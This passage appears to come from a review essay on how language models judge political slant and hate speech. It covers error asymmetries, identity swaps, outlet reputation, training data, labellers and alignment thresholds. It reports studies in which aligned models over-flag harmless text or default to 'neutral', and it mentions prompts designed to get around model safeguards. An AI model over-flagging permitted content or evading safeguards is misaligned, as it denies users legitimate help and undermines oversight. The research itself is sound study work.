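Lin and colleagues explicitly assume that the errors come from political bias in the model and not from an inability to judge articles. But a model with no political lean would also miss more slant on one side if that side's articles were subtler. If GPT-3.5 used the same threshold for both sides, the right-leaning articles would need to be only about 0.15 standard deviations more overt, on average, to produce its whole BTI-1.

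FlipBias shows signs of such a difference. Its right-leaning articles are shorter, averaging 794 tokens (words or parts of words) against 1,111 for the left-leaning ones. Lin and colleagues also found that left-leaning sentences usually come late in an article. A model may detect slant more easily when it starts in the opening paragraphs of a short article.

In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) scored 408,464 American news episodes from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). More than 90% of Fox News episodes fell outside the neutral range of 40 to 60, compared with about 55% of MSNBC's and 30% of CNN's. If researchers labelled every MSNBC episode "left" and every Fox episode "right", a fair model would appear to miss far more slant on the left.

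This evidence is partly circular because the scores come from a program trained on GPT-4o's ratings. If GPT-4o leaned left, it might have rated MSNBC as too neutral. But Dutta and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings closely matched those of human coders, and four other models with different political leanings produced the same pattern.

The size of the difference also depends on the year. MSNBC's typical score fell from 46.1 (nearly neutral) in 2013–2016 to 34.3 in 2017–2020, while Fox's rose from 68.6 to 74.9 between the same periods. The same model could therefore get different BTI values on news from different years.

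A program that predicts political bias without processing full articles can still make more errors on one political side than the other. Rönnback, Emmery and Brighton (2025), in *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets*, trained a neural network to predict an outlet's political rating from statistics such as the topics it covers and the tone of its articles. The network classified right-wing outlets most accurately and left-wing and left-leaning ones least accurately. Because it was not trained on millions of political opinions, its errors must reflect the data it received. The data included factuality and credibility ratings from the site that supplied the political labels, which may have made right-wing outlets easier to identify.

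Faulty labels can distort BTI-1 in either direction. When Chen and colleagues checked headlines, they found the outlet labels less reliable on the right than on the left. If some of FlipBias's "right" articles are really centrist, a model that correctly calls them "center" will get a lower BTI-1. GPT-3.5's true lean could then be larger than 0.06. Lin and colleagues list their reliance on human labels as a limitation.

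Lin and colleagues also looked for a political lean in GPT-3.5's own writing by asking it to continue articles from their opening words. They counted the continuations that resembled either a left-leaning or a right-leaning article. Between 53% and 55% of these resembled the left-leaning one when the model saw 20 to 160 tokens, but only 41% did when it saw 320. When they measured resemblance with a different program, the share was close to 50% for the shortest openings and 58% for the longest. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show whether the model leaned left.

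### Newer models and the "center" default

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave nine newer models 12,000 articles from the collection of Baly and colleagues, divided equally between the three labels. The prompt included a few worked examples. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 48.0% of the time, GPT-5 47.5%, Grok 4 42.9%, DeepSeek V3.2 37.3%, and Ministral 3, a small open model, 33.5%. The highest kappa was 0.22, although with equal numbers of each label kappa is just accuracy on a different scale.

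All five commercial models labelled too many articles "center". Claude and GPT-5 did so less than the others, which helps explain why they scored best. Except for DeepSeek, the commercial models also largely agreed with one another, so checking an article with another company's model would often produce the same mistake. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training encourages cautious, centrist answers, but they did not test this.

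Llama 3.1, a small open model, tended to place articles further right than their labels did. Kennedy and colleagues describe this as a left-wing bias. Lin and colleagues made the same inference, and it is open to the same objections here.

The rest of their study shows why it is hard to separate the reader's political lean from the writer's. They asked the models to summarise 1,000 articles with a left-wing or right-wing slant, then used Gemini 3 Pro to label the summaries.

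| Model that wrote the summaries | Left-slanted summaries labelled "left" | Right-slanted summaries labelled "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |

Across the models, most of Gemini's errors were summaries it labelled "center". It missed slant more often on the right than on the left, which by the logic of BTI-1 means it leans right. But the models may have written milder summaries when told to lean right. Gemini correctly labelled between 32% and 83% of right-slanted summaries, depending on which of the five models wrote them. Having people rate how strongly each summary leans would help separate the two explanations.

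Models also tend to choose neutral answers in disputes outside American left–right politics. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), Banik, Rahman and colleagues studied headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Three researchers sorted the texts into seven categories, including "biased against Israel", "biased against Palestine" and "unbiased". GPT-5 chose the same category as the researchers for 55.3% of 2,961 texts, with a kappa of 0.34. It often answered "unbiased" when a text was subtle or belonged to a rarer category.

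On another sample of 877 texts, most of them unbiased or unclear, GPT-5's accuracy was higher, at 68%, but its kappa was only 0.09. Accuracy was higher mostly because neutral texts were so common.

Banik and colleagues report how often RoBERTa-MNLI, a much smaller and older model, missed bias against each side. Even when given definitions of the categories, it missed more than half of the texts labelled "biased against Palestine" and 42% of those labelled "biased against Israel". It also flagged a third of the neutral texts as biased.

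This difference could come from the labelling rules as well as from the model. The researchers' guidelines give a headline about President Biden responding to a "Hamas Terrorist Attack" as an example of bias against Palestine, because it uses "terrorist" without mentioning Palestinian grievances. Many readers would call that headline factual. A model that agreed with them would be marked as missing bias against Palestine in this headline and others like it. The guidelines also treat "occupation" as a sign of bias against Israel, but the two words may not be equally common in the news. Researchers would have to relabel the disputed texts under a different rule to find out how much of the gap remained.

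### Swapping the sides

A fairer test applies the group swap to politics, changing only which side a text criticises. For example, a researcher could compare a model's verdicts on "Democrats rammed the bill through in a midnight vote" and "Republicans rammed the bill through in a midnight vote". Because the wording is otherwise the same, neither sentence is more overt, and neither needs a human label.

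Suppose a model judges 500 such pairs. It flags both sentences in 300 pairs and neither in 120. In 50 pairs it flags only the attack on Democrats, and in 30 only the attack on Republicans. The model is therefore four percentage points more likely to flag an attack on Democrats. If it favoured neither party, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about once in 30 tests.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, ran this kind of test on a related task. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and presented each one both without a party name and attributed to each of four parties: the Greens, the center-left SPÖ, the center-right ÖVP and the far-right FPÖ. Two GPT models and two Llama models classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

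Attributing a statement to the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call it positive, while attributing it to the FPÖ made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. Attributing it to the SPÖ also made them more likely to call it positive, but by less. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, only the Greens' and the FPÖ's names had affected human coders' judgments.

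Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people. In the analysis behind this comparison, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive verdict by 45.6 percentage points for models and 22 for people. The analysis may exaggerate this difference because it measures the effect relative to the random variation in each group's answers, and models set to give consistent answers vary less than ten different people do.

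These changes may be reasonable. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" is vague, and a reader who knows the party can better guess what it means. This reasoning applies less to judgements about loaded wording, since "rammed the bill through" is loaded whichever party did it. The Austrian results show that models use party names, but not that they would flag slanted language less often when it comes from one side.

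Sentences for such tests must still make sense after one politician is swapped for another. A sentence about a president signing a treaty may become false if the substitute never held that office, and the model might then react to the mistake. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) excludes sentences that mention specific events, unique roles or other details that identify the original politician. It also checks for relationships with other people that would not make sense after the swap. The remaining sentences are easier to compare but less like real political news, which is full of such details.

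Researchers have also used swaps to study votes and international conflicts. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) keeps the text of a motion fixed, changes the party named as its proposer, and measures how often a model's vote differs from its vote when no party is named. Shifts in a party's favour were generally small to moderate, but they varied substantially between models and political settings.

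*Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps countries in descriptions of legally equivalent actions, covering 5,600 pairs of prompts and seven open models. All seven models treated countries in tension or at war less evenly than fictional or uncontested countries. Any change of name may slightly alter a model's answers, and the fictional countries show by how much. Part of the unevenness came from models refusing to answer, or rejecting the premise, for one country but not the other. The study examined the models' own analyses, so it does not show how they would judge someone else's article for bias.

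Changing a text's supposed author can have a similar effect, even if the text mentions neither side. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement, once with no author named and nine times with different authors named, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

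When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. When the author was described as "a person from China", all four models agreed less. Agreement fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international relations topics. On those topics, it fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 points for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

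In one case, DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The model was therefore judging whether the opinion suited the author, although its task was to evaluate the statement.

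The effect was sometimes positive. For statements about the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more when the author was Chinese (1.2 points) and slightly less when the author was American (1.5 points). Germani and Spitale measured agreement rather than verdicts on bias, and a reader can agree with a slanted article. Still, their results are a good reason to remove bylines and outlet names before asking a model about an article's wording, or at least to check whether removing them changes the verdict.

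### Judging an outlet by its name

Models can rate many news outlets without seeing any of their articles. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked Llama 3.3, Mixtral and GPT-OSS to rate the political bias and credibility of 27 American and 20 German outlets, giving the models only each outlet's name and country. They compared these ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates outlets, and with surveys of people from different political groups.

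The table gives the rank correlations for the American outlets. A value of 1 means two sets of ratings rank the outlets in the same order, and a negative value means the orders tend to be reversed.

| Ratings compared | Media Bias/Fact Check | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, political bias | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check, political bias | – | 0.86 | 0.75 |
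| Models, credibility | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check, credibility | – | 0.72 | −0.47 |

The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but so was Media Bias/Fact Check, and by a wider margin. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that the models' apparent left lean may come from their agreement with experts. However, the correlations cannot show whether the experts at Media Bias/Fact Check are right about credibility or share a political lean with Democrats.

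In Germany, the models' bias ratings correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with those of every political group. Their credibility ratings matched the groups' much less closely and were not consistently closer to the left's. Llama's were closer to those of the "liberal right" than to those of either left-wing group. A model's alignment with one side in American politics therefore does not reliably predict how it will rate the press in other countries.

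The models may also have memorised the ratings. GPT-OSS mentioned AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check in 1.8% of its explanations, and a model can use a rating without mentioning it. Rank correlations also barely change if a model places every outlet one step too far to the left, so they can show that a model orders outlets much as people do, but not that it puts the centre in the same place.

Language models seem to do worse on less familiar outlets. Rönnback and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 to place news websites in one of five categories from left to right, and compared the results with those of their own neural network. Both language models called most of the sites "least biased". GPT-4o mini matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating 55.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 53.1%. Always answering "least biased" would have matched it 45.4% of the time, and the best neural network matched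 it 76.5% of the time.

Rönnback and colleagues call the language models' performance poor and suggest that many of the sites were too obscure to appear often in the models' training data. The results are less bad than they first appear, because human raters also disagree. Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides gave the same rating to only 57% of the 293 outlets both had rated, although the models judged a different set of outlets.

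If models default to "least biased" because an outlet is obscure, their errors could fall unevenly on left and right even if the models have no political lean. Suppose a country's left-wing outlets are mostly famous newspapers and its right-wing outlets are mostly small websites. A model that recognises the newspapers and labels every unfamiliar site "least biased" would miss far more slant on the right. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model's errors on left-wing and right-wing outlets with similar traffic.

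## What training data and human labels contribute

A language model's information about a news outlet comes only from its training text, which contains a lot about the New York Times and very little about most local websites. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 the web addresses of 5,877 outlets, without any articles, and asked it to place them on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. The prompt allowed GPT-4 to give no rating, and it gave none for 66% of the outlets. Where it did give a rating, its ranking closely matched that of Media Bias/Fact Check (a rank correlation of 0.89), and it placed outlets only 0.08 steps further left on average.

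Each extra point on a ten-point popularity scale cut the odds that GPT-4 would decline to rate an outlet by about 70%. Among equally popular outlets, the odds were about a ninth as high for left-wing outlets as for centrist ones, and about one twenty-fifth as high for right-wing outlets. A researcher who dropped the unrated outlets would lose much of the center, making the press look more polarized than it is. At equal popularity, the sample would also lose more left-wing outlets than right-wing ones. GPT-4's ratings were least reliable for the least popular quarter of outlets, where the correlation fell to 0.64.

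Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5. They asked it about each outlet's position on subjects such as gun rights and taxes, then trained small classifiers on its answers. The best one matched Media Bias/Fact Check's label of left, center or right for 93.5% of outlets. Its errors were more common among rarely visited sites and outlets outside the United States, but the paper shows this only in graphs, without error rates.

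### When a reputation replaces a reading

A model can reproduce an outlet's reputation without being able to detect slant in its articles. Mujahid and colleagues also asked several models to rate outlets directly, once from the name alone and once with summaries of five articles. Llama 3 70B was right 87% of the time from the name and 75% with the summaries. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 87% to 32%, about chance level for three equally common labels. GPT-3.5's rose from 64% to 73%.

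The two tests are not directly comparable. The published rates imply that the first covered 429 outlets and the second only 100, with a different mix of labels. Llama 3 70B wrote the summaries for all the models and may have removed slanted wording. Mistral's results from names are almost identical to Llama 2's in every category, which is odd for models from different companies. Still, a model that rates outlets accurately may be recalling what people say about them, so its score is weak evidence that it can judge an unfamiliar text.

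Suppose a model has learned that 80% of a famous outlet's articles lean right. It then reads an article whose wording is half as likely to appear in a right-leaning article as in any other. The odds that the article leans right fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which is still a probability of 67%. If the model starts at 33% for an unfamiliar outlet, the same article gets a probability of 20%. This is a sound way to estimate an article's political leaning, but not to judge whether its wording is slanted.

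Outlets' reputations also go out of date. A model whose training text describes The Bulwark as conservative may keep treating it that way after AllSides has moved its rating to the left.

Relevant information about a source does not always make a model more accurate. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) had models check 3,547 statements by Republicans and Democrats. Of these, 62% of the Republican statements and 44% of the Democratic ones were labeled false, so the speaker's party was a potentially useful clue. Yet Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 were most accurate when given only the statement.

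### Partisan training text

Training text also contains opinions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether these opinions can change a model's verdicts. They filtered openly hateful text out of four sources: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning ones. They then continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, separately on each source. Finally, they trained all four versions on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation, with the same settings. Only the partisan text differed between versions, so the experiment provides causal evidence.

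The table gives each version's score, in percent, on hate speech aimed at five of the ten groups in the test.

| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men | Christians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 89.6 |
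| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 87.7 |

For six of the ten groups, including Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, both left-trained versions scored higher than both right-trained ones. The reverse was true only for white people. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-trained models tend to be better at identifying hatred of dominant groups such as men and white people, but the version trained on right-leaning Reddit had the lowest score for men.

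Most of these differences are only one or two percentage points, and the single score for each group does not show whether a version missed more hatred or raised more false alarms. The differences may also come from the forums' subject matter rather than their political opinions. Left-leaning forums may contain more discussion of racism and homophobia, and a model trained on them could learn to recognise more coded insults.

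Overall performance differed more for misinformation. Balanced accuracy was 88.8% for the original RoBERTa, 88.6% for the version trained on left-leaning news and 86.0% for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit. Feng and colleagues report that left-trained versions were stricter with false items from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from left-leaning ones, while right-trained versions did the opposite. For example, both left-trained versions accepted an item labelled "fake" that quoted Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint, and both right-trained versions rejected it. The verdicts were reversed for a "fake" item about Donald Trump's claims on crime.

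Retraining can also shift the politics of a model much larger than RoBERTa. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers from a free-market standpoint. The answers were in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. On subjects it had not been trained on, such as criminal justice and the environment, the model's answers then moved to the right by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved them 0.17 to the left. Even 50 examples of workplace advice, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved them 0.15 to the left. The shifts were smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model (0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left).

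This is also causal evidence, but it concerns a model's opinions. Graham and colleagues did not ask the retrained models to judge whether other people's texts were biased, so the study does not show whether Feng and colleagues' result holds for large models.

Two other studies tested newer models on hate speech, but changed the prompt instead of the training. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models adopt political personas. One test used 10,000 statements from a collection that Feng and colleagues had also used. The personas barely affected overall accuracy, but models called content harmful more readily under some personas than under others. On a task with political targets, models tended to defend their persona's side and play down harmful content aimed at the other side.

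*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and found that personas had a modest effect on hate-speech detection compared with model size and the group under attack. Persona experiments may understate what retraining can do. When Graham and colleagues put five of their training examples in a prompt, GPT-4.1's answers on other subjects usually shifted in the same direction as after retraining, but by much less.

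Debevc and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on political questionnaires to predict a model's verdicts. They used the Political Compass Test, which turns answers to 62 statements into an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Changing only the language of the test often shifted a model's scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Feng and colleagues had used the same test and found that training on partisan news moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of only 0.64 points, which could be measurement error. Training on left-leaning Reddit content moved it by 6 points, a shift that measurement error is much less likely to explain.

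### Who supplies the labels

People's beliefs affect what they call offensive, and a model trained on their labels can learn those beliefs as if they were facts about the text. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and conservatives rated them as less racist than liberals did (−0.44).

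For harmless posts in African American English, the pattern reversed but was very weak, with a correlation of 0.09 between racist beliefs and ratings for racism. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in this dialect as both more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Black and white participants in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect, so hiring labellers of different races may not be enough to balance the labels.

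These are correlations, and people who differ in one belief usually differ in others too. The evidence that such beliefs affect deployed systems is even weaker. On anti-Black posts, Perspective API's scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. That difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the comparison does not show who labelled the system's training data.

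The choice of labellers can affect the label even when no individual changes their mind. Suppose three quarters of union supporters think "The governor caved to the teachers' union" is biased, but only a quarter of other readers do. Two research teams that each hire 12 people to label the sentence could get different results if one hires mostly union supporters and the other hires mostly other readers.

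| | Union supporters who say "biased" | Others who say "biased" | Total | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 7 of 12 | Biased |
| Team 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 | Neutral |

Union supporters gave the same answers in both teams, and so did the other labelers. Only the mix of people differed. If this happens with many sentences about unions, a model trained on the first team's labels will learn a lower threshold for flagging criticism of unions as biased.

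Averaging ratings hides the same split. If half the labellers give a sentence 1 out of 5 for bias and half give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had found it moderately biased. Sap and colleagues recommend collecting and reporting labellers' attitudes and modelling the variation in their answers. If researchers keep each person's answers, they can calculate a model's false positive rate separately against each group of labellers.

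### Labels written by other models

Human labels are expensive, so Horych and colleagues tested whether models could label the data instead. Three small open models labelled 64,712 news sentences by majority vote. The researchers kept 48,330 of these, balanced so that half the sentences from each part of the political spectrum were labelled biased. They trained RoBERTa on about 34,000 of them and compared it with a RoBERTa trained on about 3,000 human-labelled sentences from BABE. They also trained a version on only 3,000 of the model-labelled sentences.

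The table shows the results on 1,000 other BABE sentences. The last three columns are based on the assumption that about 56% of these sentences are biased, as in the expanded BABE collection.

| Source of verdicts | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three models | 82.3% | 85.2% | 18% | 1.84 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa, 34,000 model labels | 81.4% | 87.5% | 15% | 1.94 | 0.08 |
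| RoBERTa, 3,000 model labels | 85.9% | 82.9% | 22% | 1.83 | −0.16 |
| RoBERTa, 3,000 human labels | 77.2% | 91.6% | 9% | 2.09 | 0.30 |

The classifiers trained on model labels had lower thresholds than the one trained on human labels. They caught more of the biased sentences but wrongly flagged more of the neutral ones. With equal amounts of training data, the false positive rate was more than twice as high with model labels.

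The larger classifier did slightly better than the three-model vote that produced its labels, which is possible because training tends to average out random mistakes. If the three models mislabel a few sentences for no consistent reason, the classifier has no pattern to learn from those mistakes. But if they regularly label sentences as biased for quoting an insult, the classifier will learn to do the same.

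The experiment does not prove that the labels caused the lower threshold, because the training sentences also differed. A cleaner test would be to train a classifier on the BABE training sentences after the three models had relabeled them. The classifier trained on human labels also had the advantage of being tested on sentences from the same collection as its training data. On BASIL, which was new to both classifiers, the one trained on 34,000 model labels had higher recall (50% against 38%), and both had precision of about 17%. Horych and colleagues say both often flagged informational bias, which did not count as biased in this test.

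They also tested both classifiers on sentences with small changes. When they inserted loaded words such as "shockingly" into neutral sentences, the classifier trained on model labels flagged the sentences as biased, as expected, 66% of the time, compared with 41% for the classifier trained on human labels. Replacing one minority with another, or "Buddha" with "Christ", should not matter, but it changed the first classifier's output 15% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the second. On short factual sentences, the classifier trained on model labels raised slightly fewer false alarms (3.6% against 4.9%), so it did not over-flag every kind of text.

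### What closed training data hides

Researchers can examine training text directly only when developers publish it. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from the published training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to sort them by political lean. The pretraining collections contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The researchers then compared each model's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions in its training data, and found an average correlation of 0.88.

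Ceron and colleagues state that the high correlation between models' views and their training data does not establish cause. The positions in the pretraining collections were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon's views would therefore probably match OLMo's training data almost as well as its own, so a close match between a model and its own training data is weak evidence that its views came from that particular collection.

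The size of the left–right imbalance is also uncertain. In a check, the sorting models wrongly assigned 14% of neutral news articles to the left or right. They assigned only 6% of the documents in OLMo's main pretraining collection to either side, so they must make this mistake less often on ordinary web pages, but neutral documents sorted by mistake could still account for much of that 6%. A separate count, based on the ratings of the news outlets in the data, found an imbalance in the same direction.

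The match between data and views was already strong in OLMo before its later training, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.92. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) likewise concludes that models' uneven treatment of different parties' texts comes from pretraining and that later instruction training hardly changes it. That study measured how well models predicted and translated the texts, not whether the models called them biased.

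The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat even this limited analysis on those models. Outsiders also cannot check whether a model's training data included the BABE sentences or the AllSides ratings. If it did, a good score may partly reflect memorization. They cannot find out who labelled the examples used in later training, how often those people disagreed, or whether the labels were generated by another model. Fine-tuning services let researchers change the last stage of a closed model's training, as Graham and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, but not its pretraining. If two closed models flag different articles, outsiders can measure the difference but cannot tell how much of it comes from the pretraining text, the labels or alignment.

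## How alignment shifts the threshold

Alignment could make a model flag more or less text as biased, depending on which mistakes the training penalises. Developers usually start by training the pretrained model on example answers that people wrote or approved. They then collect many thousands of comparisons in which people, or another model that applies written rules, choose the better of two answers. A separate model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers will be preferred and scores them accordingly. Further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score highly.

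Suppose a user asks whether an article about a strike is biased, and there is a 40% chance that it is, given the evidence. One company's raters dislike answers that overlook slant. If its training penalizes a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the model should flag the article. Another company's raters dislike answers that seem to take sides, and "This article is biased against the union" sounds partisan to them. If its training penalizes a false alarm four times as heavily as a miss, the threshold is 0.8 and the model should answer "neutral". The two models could be equally good at detecting slant and still disagree about this article.

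Companies may never train a model specifically to judge whether text is biased. Many of their rules cover what the model itself writes, such as rules against insulting a social group or volunteering a political opinion. But training on those rules could affect how it judges other people's writing. Calling a borderline joke "not hateful" might resemble the answers that safety training penalised, while calling a politician's speech "neutral" might resemble the answers that neutrality training rewarded. If so, the same model would over-flag hate speech and under-flag political lean.

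Two of the three small models that Kotte tested fit this pattern. Mistral and Qwen wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless tweets as hate speech, but they underestimated political opposition. Human annotators labeled 67.5% of 280 tweets about abortion as opposing it, while the two models each labeled 43.9% that way. Zephyr, the third model, found even less opposition (27.9%), but it did not over-flag offensive language. It missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of inoffensive ones. Zephyr's developers had trained it heavily on preferences, so more preference training does not always lead to more flags.

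Mistral's estimate of the share of tweets containing hate speech fell from 75.2% to 70.0% when the prompt included a reminder about safety and avoiding harm. Kotte does not attribute the differences between the models to alignment, because their pretraining also differed.

### Comparing more and less aligned models

A clean test would give the same texts to one model before and after alignment and change nothing else. The closest studies compare models that differ in other ways too.

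Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared heavily aligned models with "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety training, on implicit and explicit hate speech. The aligned models were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%. This is some evidence against the idea that removing safeguards makes a model a more objective judge, but accuracy does not show whether either group over-flagged. The size of the gap is also uncertain. It was about three times as large in the 2025 preprint, which reported 78.7% for the aligned models and the same 64.1% for the uncensored ones. The later version also attributes the differences to "censorship-as-deployed", not to safety alignment in isolation.

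*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) reports false alarms and misses for two models from the same family, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version that DeepSeek retrained on reasoning written by a larger model. Hu tested these and several other models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety tests. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | d′ | c |
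|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.40 | −1.23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.5% | 20.8% | 1.79 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 2.05 | −0.42 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 2.26 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 2.16 | 0.22 |

The two Llama models behaved very differently, so training after pretraining probably matters a lot. But the comparison does not isolate a change in threshold, because the retrained model was also much better at telling harmful items from harmless ones and, unlike the original, reasoned before answering. Option A always meant "flag", so the original's answers may also partly reflect a tendency to choose the first option.

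Only one of Hu's seven tests, ToxiGen, is about prejudice against groups. The others cover subjects such as dangerous requests to chatbots and immoral acts, so these rates are indirect evidence about bias judgements.

### Do newer models still over-flag?

Some early aligned models flagged many harmless remarks. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on three collections of implicit hate speech, which expresses contempt without openly hateful words. On two of the collections, Llama 2 and Mixtral mostly had higher recall than precision, which happens when false alarms outnumber misses. On one of those two, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt.

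Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to harmless texts that mention both a sensitive group and a sensitive topic, such as the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime and expresses no hatred. The models over-flagged much less on the third collection, whose harmless texts lacked this combination. GPT-3.5, also an aligned model, if anything tended to miss hatred. The study therefore showed that two aligned models over-flagged, but not that alignment caused it.

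Correcting such a model by accepting only its most confident flags would have been difficult. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model for a percentage, counting how often its answer stayed the same across different prompts, and reading the probability it assigned to its answer. With each method, the scores clustered in a narrow range regardless of how hard the texts were. Mixtral's stated percentages were no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The probabilities worked best, but on the hardest collection a correct answer had a higher probability than an incorrect one only about 65% of the time.

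The models' confidence was more useful in Hu's tests, although they were still overconfident. On average, they were 94% confident and 74% accurate. If the less confident half of the items had gone to human reviewers, the models' error rate on the other half would have been 15%, compared with 26% across all items.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* uses "safer" to describe what models write, not whether they over-flag. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hate speech in the experiment, even with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. A different model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether texts were hateful, and the paper checked its verdicts against human labels for 7,838 texts. GPT-5-mini raised 748 false alarms (a false positive rate of about 18%) and labeled 270 hateful texts "non-hate" (a recall of about 92%). On a newer sample of 900 texts, false alarms again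 outnumbered misses, by 58 to 19.

GPT-5-mini therefore still leaned towards flagging, though far less than Mistral did on tweets. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards not flagging in Hu's tests. The texts, prompts and definitions of harm all differed, so the results are compatible, but they rule out any general claim that newer models over-flag or that they have stopped doing so.

A high false alarm rate can also have a simpler cause than alignment. The HateBench replication suggests that Perspective API's many false alarms about gay people may have come from the cut-off it used for the API's scores, because the original study's results did not show the pattern.

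### The pull towards "neutral"

In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) looked for a link between safety training and neutral verdicts. In an earlier project, they had collected over 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-3.5 called most posts neutral, but the researchers and subject experts judged most of them pro-Russian.

They then gave the posts to Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon. They had ranked these models by how often each refused to complete prompts that invited stereotypes, such as "Why are old women". Llama 2 refused most often and also labeled the most posts neutral, followed in both rankings by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match exactly one time in 24.

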